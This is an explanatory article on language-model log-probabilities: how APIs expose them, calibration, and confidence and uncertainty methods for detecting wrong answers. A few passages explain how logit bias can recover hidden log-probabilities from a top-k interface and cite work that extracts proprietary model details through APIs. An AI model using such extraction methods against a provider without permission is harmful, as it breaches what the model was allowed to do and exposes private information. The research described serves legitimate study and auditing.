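# Access to language-model log-probabilities: its value to users and researchers, and the extraction risk

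## Log-probabilities and the interfaces that return them

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Tokens are units of text that are often shorter than a word. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports vocabularies of about 32,000 tokens for Meta's early LLaMA models and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4. To write a reply, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get probabilities for the next token. Most people never see these probabilities, because the company that serves the model decides whether to send them along with the text. Companies that do send them usually send their logarithms, called log-probabilities or logprobs.

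Returning log-probabilities is contested because they are useful to customers but also let outsiders learn things about the model that its maker keeps private. A customer can use them to set a confidence threshold for an automatic classifier, or to decide when an autocomplete suggestion is worth showing; OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) demonstrates both with short programs. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used log-probabilities from a commercial interface to estimate the size of the internal vectors in one of OpenAI's models. They then proposed the same kind of measurement as a way for customers to detect when a provider changes the model without notice. They prefer to call the leak a feature, though they write that providers may see it as a bug to patch. Withholding log-probabilities removes both the benefit and the leak,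 so the case for doing so depends on how large each is.

### From logits to log-probabilities

The last layer of the network gives each token a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It exponentiates each score, which makes it positive, and divides by the total, which makes the results add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

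Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is" only three tokens have an appreciable probability, *Canberra*, *Sydney* and *Melbourne*, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Their natural logarithms are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. A log-probability is at most zero, which means certainty, and each decrease of about 0.69 halves the probability.

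The three log-probabilities are 1 apart, as the logits were. Log-probabilities preserve the differences between logits but not their overall level, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would have given the same values. A complete set of log-probabilities therefore contains everything in the logits except one constant, which is why people who study a model's internals from outside care about them so much.

### The log-probability of a whole text

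An answer is usually several tokens long. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with everything before it in view. Long products quickly become tiny, and logarithms turn them into sums that are easier to handle:

log P(a | q) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36, and the log-probabilities −0.22, −0.69 and −0.11 add up to −1.02. The model need not have written the answer. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data into a model's answers, joins a question and a reference answer into one sequence and takes the probability of each answer token given the reference tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. If the model reasons before it answers, the sequence includes the reasoning, so the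 answer's probability could change with different reasoning.

Summed log-probabilities tend to be lower for longer texts, regardless of quality, because each extra token adds a term that is zero or negative. *LBR* (2026), which deals with recommendation systems that choose products by scoring their titles, warns that this could push sellers towards unnaturally short titles. The common fix is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. *LUMOS* does this and then exponentiates the result, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

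Averaging log-probabilities over tokens introduces its own bias. Suppose one word is a single token with probability 0.4, while a rival word splits into a first piece with probability 0.2 and a second with probability 0.98, because hardly anything else can follow the first. The sum ranks the single-token word higher, since its probability is 0.4 against 0.196. The average ranks the rival higher, with a geometric mean of 0.44. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found the same effect in real models when scoring singular and plural verbs. After the early stages of training, the average for a two-token singular verb was always higher than the score of the one-token plural. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* found that averaging also often over-corrects on multiple-choice benchmarks and favours longer answers. *LBR* attributes the problem to treating all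 tokens as equally informative, when some are almost forced by what came before. The sum has a clear meaning, the log-probability of that token sequence, but an average is a heuristic, and two people who score the same answers can rank them differently without either having made an error.

The log-probability of a text also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. A tokenizer, the program that does this, always divides a given text in the same way, but the vocabulary permits other divisions. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gives the example of "cat" with a space before it, which could be one token, a space followed by "cat", or a space followed by smaller fragments. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that even "Hello, world" has hundreds of possible encodings. A model gives each encoding some probability, so the true probability of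 a string is the sum over all its encodings. Standard practice scores only the encoding that the tokenizer produces, which makes the result too low. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimated the full sums for a range of models and found a gap in log-likelihood of no more than 0.5% in most cases, with larger gaps for data with many long, complex words.

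Average log-probabilities per token can mislead when the models being compared use different tokenizers. If one tokenizer cuts a passage into 100 tokens and another cuts it into 120, and both models give the whole passage a log-probability of −240, the averages are −2.4 and −2.0. The second model looks better only because its tokens are smaller. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* converts the per-token figure back to a total for the text before comparing two models. Dividing by the number of bytes, one of the options in EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization*, also gives a denominator that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

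### What an interface can disclose

A provider can pass on more or less of all this. In the Canberra example the possible levels, from least to most, look like this:

| Level of disclosure | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Text only | *Canberra* |
| Log-probability of the sampled token | *Canberra* −0.41 |
| Top-k log-probabilities, here with k = 2 | *Canberra* −0.41, *Sydney* −1.41 |
| Prompt scoring | The user submits "The capital of Australia is Melbourne" and receives −2.41 for the last word, with values for the earlier tokens |
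| Full vocabulary | −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and a value for each of the tens of thousands of other tokens |

A top-k list also limits how probable the tokens it leaves out can be. The two tokens in the example have a combined probability of 0.910, so all the others share the remaining 0.090, and none of them can be more likely than the last one listed. Short lists often cover nearly all of the probability, because at many positions a single token is close to certain. OpenAI's chat completion interface returns at most 20 tokens per position, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log-probabilities, between 5 and 20 at a time.

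Prompt scoring differs from the other steps on the ladder because it returns values for text the user chooses, such as a sentence from a grammar test or a page from a book. A top-k list gives values only at positions in the text the model generated, and if *Melbourne* falls outside the list, the user gets no value for it. The open-source server program vLLM has separate settings for generated tokens and prompt tokens, and either setting can return values for the whole vocabulary. Another vLLM option, which fits the ladder less neatly, lets the user name up to 128 tokens and returns the values of those tokens and the sampled token. This is far less than the full list, but it is enough for a classifier with a fixed set of labels.

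Full-vocabulary output contains about 100,000 numbers for each token of the reply. Finlayson and colleagues think this size is the likely reason most interfaces do not offer it, and that a wish to prevent abuse may be another. Software for people who run models themselves can also return raw logits. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* describes a setting that does this. Raw logits include a constant, shared by every token in the vocabulary, that log-probabilities leave out.

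Researchers sort these arrangements into three kinds of access. Black-box access provides only text. Grey-box access also provides some internal quantities, such as log-probabilities. White-box access provides the weights and everything computed from them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, has white-box access and can use every level in the table. Not all researchers use the terms this way. Carlini and colleagues call OpenAI's models black-box even where the interface returned top-k log-probabilities.

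### Logit bias and temperature

Many interfaces let users alter the distribution before sampling. One setting, logit bias, adds a user-specified number to the logits of chosen tokens, so that zᵢ becomes zᵢ + bᵢ in the softmax formula. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100. Values between −1 and 1 make a token slightly less or more likely, while −100 should ban it and 100 should force it. A developer might use logit bias to restrict a classifier to its permitted labels.

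A logit bias can also reveal the log-probabilities of tokens outside a top-k list. Adding 2 to the logit of *Melbourne* makes the three logits 2, 1 and 2, with probabilities of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. *Melbourne* is now level with *Canberra* and appears in the top-2 list that had excluded it. Since the bias added 2 to its logit, its log-probability without the bias must be 2 below *Canberra*'s −0.41, or −2.41. By repeating this over batches of tokens, a user can slowly recover log-probabilities for the full vocabulary from a top-k interface.

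The trick works only if the interface computes log-probabilities after applying the bias. By default, vLLM reports them from the model's raw output, before any bias, temperature or penalty, but an operator can set it to report the processed values instead. In the default mode, a bias affects which token is output but doesn't change the reported log-probabilities. Two services that both advertise log-probabilities and logit bias may therefore disclose quite different amounts of information.

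Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature exaggerates the gaps and a high one shrinks them. At T = 0.5 the example gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 it gives 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At T = 0, by convention, the program always takes the most likely token. Log-probabilities, as Chauvin and colleagues define them, refer to T = 1 whatever temperature the user has set. At T = 0, the program would therefore always choose *Canberra*, but an interface that follows this definition would still report −0.41, a probability of 0.665. This figure describes the model's distribution, and it matches how often a user will see the word only if the user samples at T = 1 with no other adjustments.

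### Why the same request returns different values

A user who sends the same request twice may get slightly different log-probabilities, even for the first token of the reply, before random sampling has had an effect. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and its routines split up their sums differently depending on the batch's size. That size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control.

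Running the same batch again gives the same result to the last bit, according to an article by Thinking Machines, an AI company. The company therefore disputes the popular explanation that results vary because parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs) can also alter a model's responses, and a commercial service is likely to send successive requests to different machines.

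In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary when only the other requests in the batch change. They ran four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor, 50 times for each configuration, and tracked the ten most likely tokens at each position. About 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5 points. The 90% figure makes the system look somewhat more stable than it is, because about 90% of the tracked probabilities were below 0.1, many of them negligible. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly, and the variation grew with the size of the batch. All the runs were on single processors, which Fu and colleagues regard as the best case.

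This pattern follows from softmax. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but a small change δ in one logit changes that token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. For δ = 0.1, that is 0.025 at p = 0.5 and only about 0.001 at p = 0.99. The log-probability changes by about (1 − p)δ, which does not shrink for unlikely tokens. If a token has a probability of one in a thousand, its log-probability changes by nearly the full 0.1, which is a relative error of about 10% in the probability. The log-probabilities of rare tokens can therefore contain noise that a chart of plain probabilities would hide.

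Log-probabilities from commercial services also vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks in August 2025, and the log-probability of each candidate token fluctuated around its average. Checking for exact equality would raise constant false alarms, so they treat each returned value as a draw from a distribution and compare averages over repeated calls. OpenAI offers a seed setting meant to make sampling repeatable, but warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed".

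## When a token probability can be read as confidence

The log-probability of a reply measures how likely the model was to produce that exact wording. Users usually want the probability that the answer is correct, which is a different number. The confidence level a model generates as text when asked can differ from both.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia replies "Canberra" with probability 0.45, "It's Canberra" with probability 0.25 and "The capital is Canberra" with probability 0.15, and names Sydney the remaining 15% of the time. A user who receives the one-word reply sees a log-probability of −0.80, which corresponds to 0.45, yet the model names Canberra 85% of the time. The figure is low mainly because the model can phrase the same answer in several ways.

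In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call the 0.85 "semantic confidence". They sort replies into classes by meaning, add up the probabilities of the replies in each class, and take the largest total. An open question has too many possible wordings to add up one by one, so they sample 50 replies per question and count how many fall into each class, which requires only text. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because a single letter stands for each answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) thought it crucial to list the options in the prompt. Otherwise "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability, although both are right.

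A token probability of 0.85 by itself only describes how often the model gives an answer. It can be read as the probability that the answer is correct if, over many questions, about 85% of the answers with that score are right. This property, called calibration, depends on both the model and the set of questions, so a single log-probability cannot establish it.

### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins of similar confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

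ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

If ten answers each have a confidence of 0.9 and seven are right, they all fall into one bin, and the ECE is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.2. Each right answer adds 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 2.5, which divided by ten gives a Brier score of 0.25. A constant confidence of 0.5 would give the same Brier score. The table compares these ten answers with two other ways of scoring them. It also includes the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

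| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the seven right answers, 0.1 for the three wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

A constant confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but does not help find the three errors. The scores in the last row find every error but have a worse ECE. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that if a model gives nearly the same confidence to every answer, and that value is close to its average accuracy, the ECE looks good even though the scores are useless for individual answers.

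### Before and after post-training

A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first with example conversations and then often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. Early measurements found good calibration before post-training and worse calibration after it. Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested base models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The largest were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. The result depended on the question format, as calibration deteriorated when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

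OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted the model's probabilities for the letters A to D against its accuracy on part of MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. The base model was "highly calibrated", and post-training reduced calibration significantly. Calibration also differed between models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), medical exam answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right 55% of the time.

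Nakkiran and colleagues propose that pretraining leads to calibration because it penalises a model according to the negative log-probability of the text that actually came next. A model with a semantic confidence of 70% on questions that it gets right 60% of the time could reduce this penalty by making its most likely answers slightly less likely. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce the penalty. They conjecture that real training finds these adjustments, which requires the network to be able to predict, before the first word of a reply, how its answers will be distributed. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward instead, so this argument is no reason to expect calibration afterwards.

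Their more than 650 experiments mostly fit this account. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters, while many post-trained models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B from successive stages of training, the base model and a version trained on example conversations were better calibrated than the third, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to another incentive in most benchmarks, which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for them reward confident guessing.

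In the broadest recent measurements of token probabilities, Müller and colleagues tested up to 20 open-weight models from five providers on four multiple-choice datasets, recording the probability of the answer letter. In most families, instruction tuning increased the expected calibration error (ECE), and many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter whatever the question. Mistral's models were an exception. The ECE was also much higher on multi-step problems than on factual recall. A developer therefore can't assume that a probability of 0.95 indicates the same accuracy across current models or across kinds of question.

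### Recalibration by temperature

The usual way to correct miscalibrated probabilities is temperature scaling. The developer collects questions with known answers, finds the temperature T at which the model's probabilities best fit those answers, and uses that T from then on. Log-probabilities work as well as logits here, because the two differ only by a constant that is the same for every option and cancels out. The user needs a log-probability for every option. If the options are the letters A to D, a top-20 list will usually include them all.

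If the ten answers in the earlier example came from two-option questions, the logits of the chosen and rejected options differed by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. A temperature of 2.6 reduces that difference to 0.85 and the confidence to 0.70, which matches the seven right answers out of ten. Accuracy doesn't change, because the options keep their order. With two options, the AUROC doesn't change either, because the ranking of the questions by confidence stays the same.

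Kadavath and colleagues adjusted the temperature of an RLHF model whose probabilities looked very badly calibrated. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations, though they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature couldn't undo. The collapsed scores that Müller and colleagues found show this kind of damage. If right and wrong answers all have a probability of 0.999, a higher temperature lowers them together without separating them.

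*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains that users of a commercial interface adjust the temperature setting by feel to make text more or less varied. Recalibration instead fits the temperature, T, to labelled answers. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) fits the calibration parameters while adapting the model. This requires the ability to train the model, so a customer who receives only its log-probabilities cannot use the method.

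### Confidence stated in words

A customer without log-probabilities can ask the model how sure it is. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes numerical statements, such as "Confidence: 0.78", from phrases such as "I am not very sure", which someone must convert into a number. Both take little compute, but they may reflect a communication style the model learned in training. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model has no direct access to its own output probabilities. The number it writes is also generated text and is not guaranteed to match the distribution from which the answer came.

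Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what models' stated confidence tracks. Eight models, including Gemma 4 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Temperature-scaled log-probabilities did not predict the choice better than correctness. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, they also separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that log-probabilities could account for, the remainder still predicted the choice to answer or abstain, but predicted correctness at close to chance.

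A method that Kadavath and colleagues call P(True) combines the two approaches. The user shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and reads the probability of the letter A. That one probability applies to the whole answer, however long, so the answer's wording matters much less. The method requires log-probabilities and shares their faults. Kadavath and colleagues got reasonable calibration from base models when the prompt included examples, but many of the newer models that Müller and colleagues tested gave almost everything a score near 1.

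### Answers that follow hidden reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and some services hide it from the user. If x is the question, y the answer and r a possible reasoning path, the probability that the model gives the answer y is a sum over all paths:

P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

When a model reasons before answering, the log-probability of its final answer token is log P(y | x, r), where x is the prompt, r is the sampled reasoning and y is the answer. It leaves out the uncertainty about which conclusion the reasoning would reach. Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning paths conclude that a sum is 12 and 40% that it is 15, and that after each path the model writes its conclusion with probability 0.99 and the other number with probability 0.01. A user who receives 15 from a path that concluded 15 sees a log-probability of −0.01, which looks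 like near-certainty. But the overall probability that the model answers 15 is 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.01 ≈ 0.40, which is a log-probability of −0.91.

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible reasoning paths, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens already allows 10⁴⁰⁰ paths of 100 tokens. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* that the probability of the entire response, reasoning included, is no substitute, because it falls with length and depends heavily on filler words that have little to do with the answer. They approximate the sum by finding at most ten tokens in the reasoning that mattered most to the answer and trying likely alternatives to each. They find those tokens using the model's attention weights, which an interface that offers only log-probabilities does not return.

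Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured how reasoning affects confidence scores computed from the answer tokens, using open-weight models that take images as well as text. When the models answered directly, these scores were often the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. When the models reasoned first, the scores ranked answers worse, even on tasks where accuracy improved. In one example, the correct length was 2 inches, but the model's confidence in its wrong answer of 3 inches rose sharply as the reasoning converged on it. The reasoning has largely determined the answer by the time the model writes it, so a high probability mostly reflects agreement with that reasoning.

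The loss varies by model. Among the text models that Müller and colleagues tested, gpt-oss and Magistral settled on an option early and gave it nearly all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their reasoning, and their final probabilities stayed spread out and were calibrated about as well as those of the base models, or better. Welch and colleagues found that rankings got worse in a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, a model related to Qwen3. These findings are compatible, since the first concerns calibration on text and the second concerns ranking on images, but they don't give developers a general rule. Kumaran's results for reasoning models are also mixed. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than log-probabilities did in four of the seven combinations of model and benchmark that allowed the comparison.

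Repeated sampling estimates P(y | x) directly, without log-probabilities. The user asks the question several times and counts how often each answer comes up. In the example above, ten samples would estimate the 0.40 with a standard error of about 0.15, but would require generating ten complete chains of reasoning. In Welch and colleagues' experiments, agreement among ten samples remained a reliable signal when the model reasoned before answering.

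Studies disagree on whether such frequencies are also calibrated. Müller and colleagues found that they were calibrated across model families and tasks, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning broke the calibration of sampled answers to mathematics problems. Base models that reasoned about school-level problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in only a weak plurality of samples. The disagreement may come partly from how calibration was measured. One of Müller and colleagues' measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even if confidence is consistently too low. Sampling will also give high confidence to a wrong answer if most reasoning paths contain the same mistake.

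### Token values along the reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, the probabilities of its reasoning tokens can reveal uncertainty that the final token's probability doesn't, but averaging them isn't a good way to measure it. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) computed four standard confidence scores from token log-probabilities at the first reasoning step. The scores were typically above 0.8 whether the final answer was right or wrong, and their rank correlation with correctness was only 0.17. Most tokens in a chain of reasoning are easy to predict from the preceding tokens, so an average can hide the few places where the answer was still undecided.

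*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) looks for those places. It restarts the model from successive points in a response, tries alternative next tokens and records the final answers. The distribution of answers can change abruptly at a single token. *Forking Fast* (2026) explains that log-probabilities make this search more efficient because they give the exact probability of each branch, so only the outcomes after it need to be estimated. In the example with 12 and 15, suppose a single token fully determines the answer, and its two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. One continuation per branch would then reveal the full distribution, whereas ten ordinary samples would leave the error of 0.15.

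Methods that use a single reasoning path need less computation. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) normalises log-probabilities along a response to identify tokens that may be decisive. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) uses signs of uncertainty in one chain of reasoning to decide whether more samples are worth the extra computation. Token-level methods require the log-probabilities of the reasoning tokens, and the search for forks also requires restarting the model from a chosen point. Users can't apply token-level methods or search for forks if a service hides the reasoning and returns log-probabilities only for the visible answer.

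## Detecting wrong answers with and without token probabilities

Developers use confidence scores to decide which answers to check by hand, withhold or send to a stronger model. How well the scores rank answers matters most for this, because recalibration can correct scores that are too high but can't fix a poor ranking. Researchers therefore compare confidence scores mainly by AUROC.

### Scores that use log-probabilities

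The simplest score is the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens, which requires no calls beyond the one that produced the answer. Some variants use the sum instead. Others use only the least likely token, since one doubtful name or number can make a whole sentence wrong. All of these scores depend on how the answer is worded as well as what it says.

Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers y to a question q:

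H = −Σ_y P(y | q) · log P(y | q)

The entropy of the model's answers is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and ln 4, about 1.39, if four options are equally likely. On a multiple-choice question, a program can compute it from one call that returns the log-probabilities of the option letters. On an open question, entropy is a sum over every possible reply, so the program has to estimate it from sampled replies. P(True) also works on open questions and adds one short call per answer.

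### Semantic entropy

Predictive entropy over whole replies counts differences in wording as uncertainty. In the earlier example, the model named Canberra in three ways, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15, and named Sydney with probability 0.15. The entropy over these four replies is 1.28, although three of them mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings instead. The program samples several replies and compares them with a second, smaller model that recognises entailment, that is, whether one statement follows from another. Two replies join the same group if each entails the other. The program then adds up the probabilities of the distinct replies in each group, rescales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes

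SE = −Σₖ pₖ · log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of group k. Suppose five samples give "Canberra" twice, "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" and "Sydney". The two groups have probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, and the semantic entropy is 0.42.

The discrete version needs only text, because it replaces each group's probability with the group's share of the samples. Four of the five samples name Canberra, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the result is 0.50. If the samples had named five different cities, the result would have been 1.61.

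Discrete semantic entropy is coarse. Five samples can be divided into groups in only seven size patterns, so the score has only seven possible values and many questions tie. If a model names Canberra 85% of the time, all five samples will match in about 44% of cases, giving a score of 0, as if the model were certain. Log-probabilities would show that the sampled replies have a combined probability of at most 0.85. With text alone, the only remedy is to take more samples.

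### Sampling against logits on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions allow a direct comparison, because researchers can compute the same entropy from logits and from samples. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (Yang and Liu, 2025) did this for six open-weight models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, drawing 20 one-token answers per question at temperature 1. Averaged over the models, entropy from samples had an AUROC of 0.673 on MMLU, compared with 0.661 for entropy from logits. On the other three exams, both methods scored about 0.60 to 0.66 and were within 0.01 of each other.

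This near-equality is expected, because at temperature 1 the share of samples that choose option B estimates the probability of B, with a standard error of at most 0.11 for 20 samples. Yang and Liu conclude that sampling generally does better, but its small advantage may come from how they marked answers. They judged each question by the most frequent sampled answer, and when the samples happen to scatter, that answer is also more likely to be wrong. Both scores were weak at detecting wrong answers, and for the smallest model they were close to chance on every exam.

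Yang and Liu also used the frequencies for conformal prediction, which returns a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The developer takes questions with known answers, calculates 1 minus the right option's frequency for each question, and finds a threshold that about 90% of these values do not exceed. For a new question, the set includes every option whose value does not exceed the threshold. If 20 samples gave A 14 times, B five times and C once, their values are 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95, so with a threshold of 0.8 the set contains A and B.

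In the tests, the average share of sets that missed the right answer stayed within the chosen limit. The guarantee requires only that the new questions resemble the labelled ones. It holds even for an uninformative score, so staying within the limit isn't evidence that frequencies are informative. A weak score leads to larger sets, which are less useful.

### Text-only methods compared

Wang and Zhang tested 24 text-only methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They used 500 questions from each of three open-ended datasets and 500 from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. The models reasoned before answering, and methods based on repeated sampling used five samples. They did not test log-probability scores, so their results only show how the text-only methods compare with one another. The table gives average AUROCs for five of the methods.

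| Method | Calls per question | Open-ended | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then state a confidence | 1 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| State probabilities for several candidate answers | 1 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 5, plus 1 for the answer | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Check the answer for contradictions with samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 5, plus 1 for the answer | 0.78 | not tested |
| Candidate probabilities, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

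In the second row's method, the model lists several answers in one reply and gives each a probability, with "none of the above" as an extra option on open-ended questions. This single call did about as well as semantic entropy on the open-ended questions and better on TruthfulQA. With GPT-5-mini, it did much better on the open-ended questions too, scoring 0.82 against 0.72 for semantic entropy. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini varies its wording more between samples, which makes agreement between them harder to detect.

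Programs that checked whether sampled answers entailed one another generally beat those that compared sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. Two answers can be similar overall and still disagree on a date or a name. On TruthfulQA, the best method had the model argue for every option before giving probabilities, and reached 0.86.

### A separately trained estimator

Another substitute is a model trained to judge other models' answers. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) collected 32,419 answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to questions from 20 benchmarks. They marked each answer right or wrong and fine-tuned an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters to predict the mark from the question and the answer. The input can also include a tag naming the benchmark and the model that answered. One pass takes about 0.1 seconds on a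 single GPU, and a version a tenth of the size did about as well.

Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.862 on new questions answered by the seven models, and averaged 0.814 on 13 models absent from its training, including GPT-6 Astra. On the main test set, removing the tags reduced its AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813. On the same set, the answering models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61, and GPT-5-mini had an AUROC of 0.53 when asked to judge the answers.

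These figures pool benchmarks on which the models' accuracy ranged from 17% to 88%, so an estimator can score well partly by distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones. Within single benchmarks the average AUROC was 0.793, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 0.653. Hayes and colleagues also held difficulty constant by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, using 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. Pinocchio's AUROC on this test was 0.726. Its score therefore depends on the answer as well as the question, but a developer whose users all ask one kind of question should expect an AUROC below 0.862. The comparison with stated confidence also favours Pinocchio, because the baseline was a plain request for a number from 0 to 100, without the candidate probabilities that worked better for Wang and Zhang.

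Pinocchio's calibration transferred less well than its ranking. Its expected calibration error averaged 0.26 on four unseen open-weight models, but fitting a correction to 100 labelled answers reduced the error to below 0.08.

Pinocchio itself depends on token probabilities. It replies with one of two tokens, one meaning incorrect and the other correct, and its score is the probability of the token meaning correct. When Hayes and colleagues had it write out a number instead, the AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.749. Developers who use Pinocchio replace a closed model's hidden log-probabilities with those of a model they run themselves.

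### Hard questions

On difficult problems, even full access to log-probabilities may not help detect wrong answers. Hayes and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on 700 questions from seven hard text benchmarks, and it answered 21% correctly. The mean token log-probability had an AUROC of 0.413, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The summed log-probability and the token entropy were close to chance, at 0.52. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476 with ten samples, and using 40 made no difference. Pinocchio reached 0.811 on the same answers.

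The same semantic-entropy program reached 0.740 on TriviaQA, where answers are short. Hayes and colleagues offer two explanations for why it failed on the hard set. The model may repeat the same wrong reasoning in every sample, and the entailment model, which was trained on pairs of short sentences, groups long answers badly.

Pinocchio leads the sampling methods when the benchmarks are pooled, but it was clearly ahead on only two of the seven, LiveBench and Humanity's Last Exam. On three others, the best sampling method matched or beat it, though Llama got only 2% to 6% of answers right on those three, too few for the rankings to be reliable.

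### Agents that ask for help

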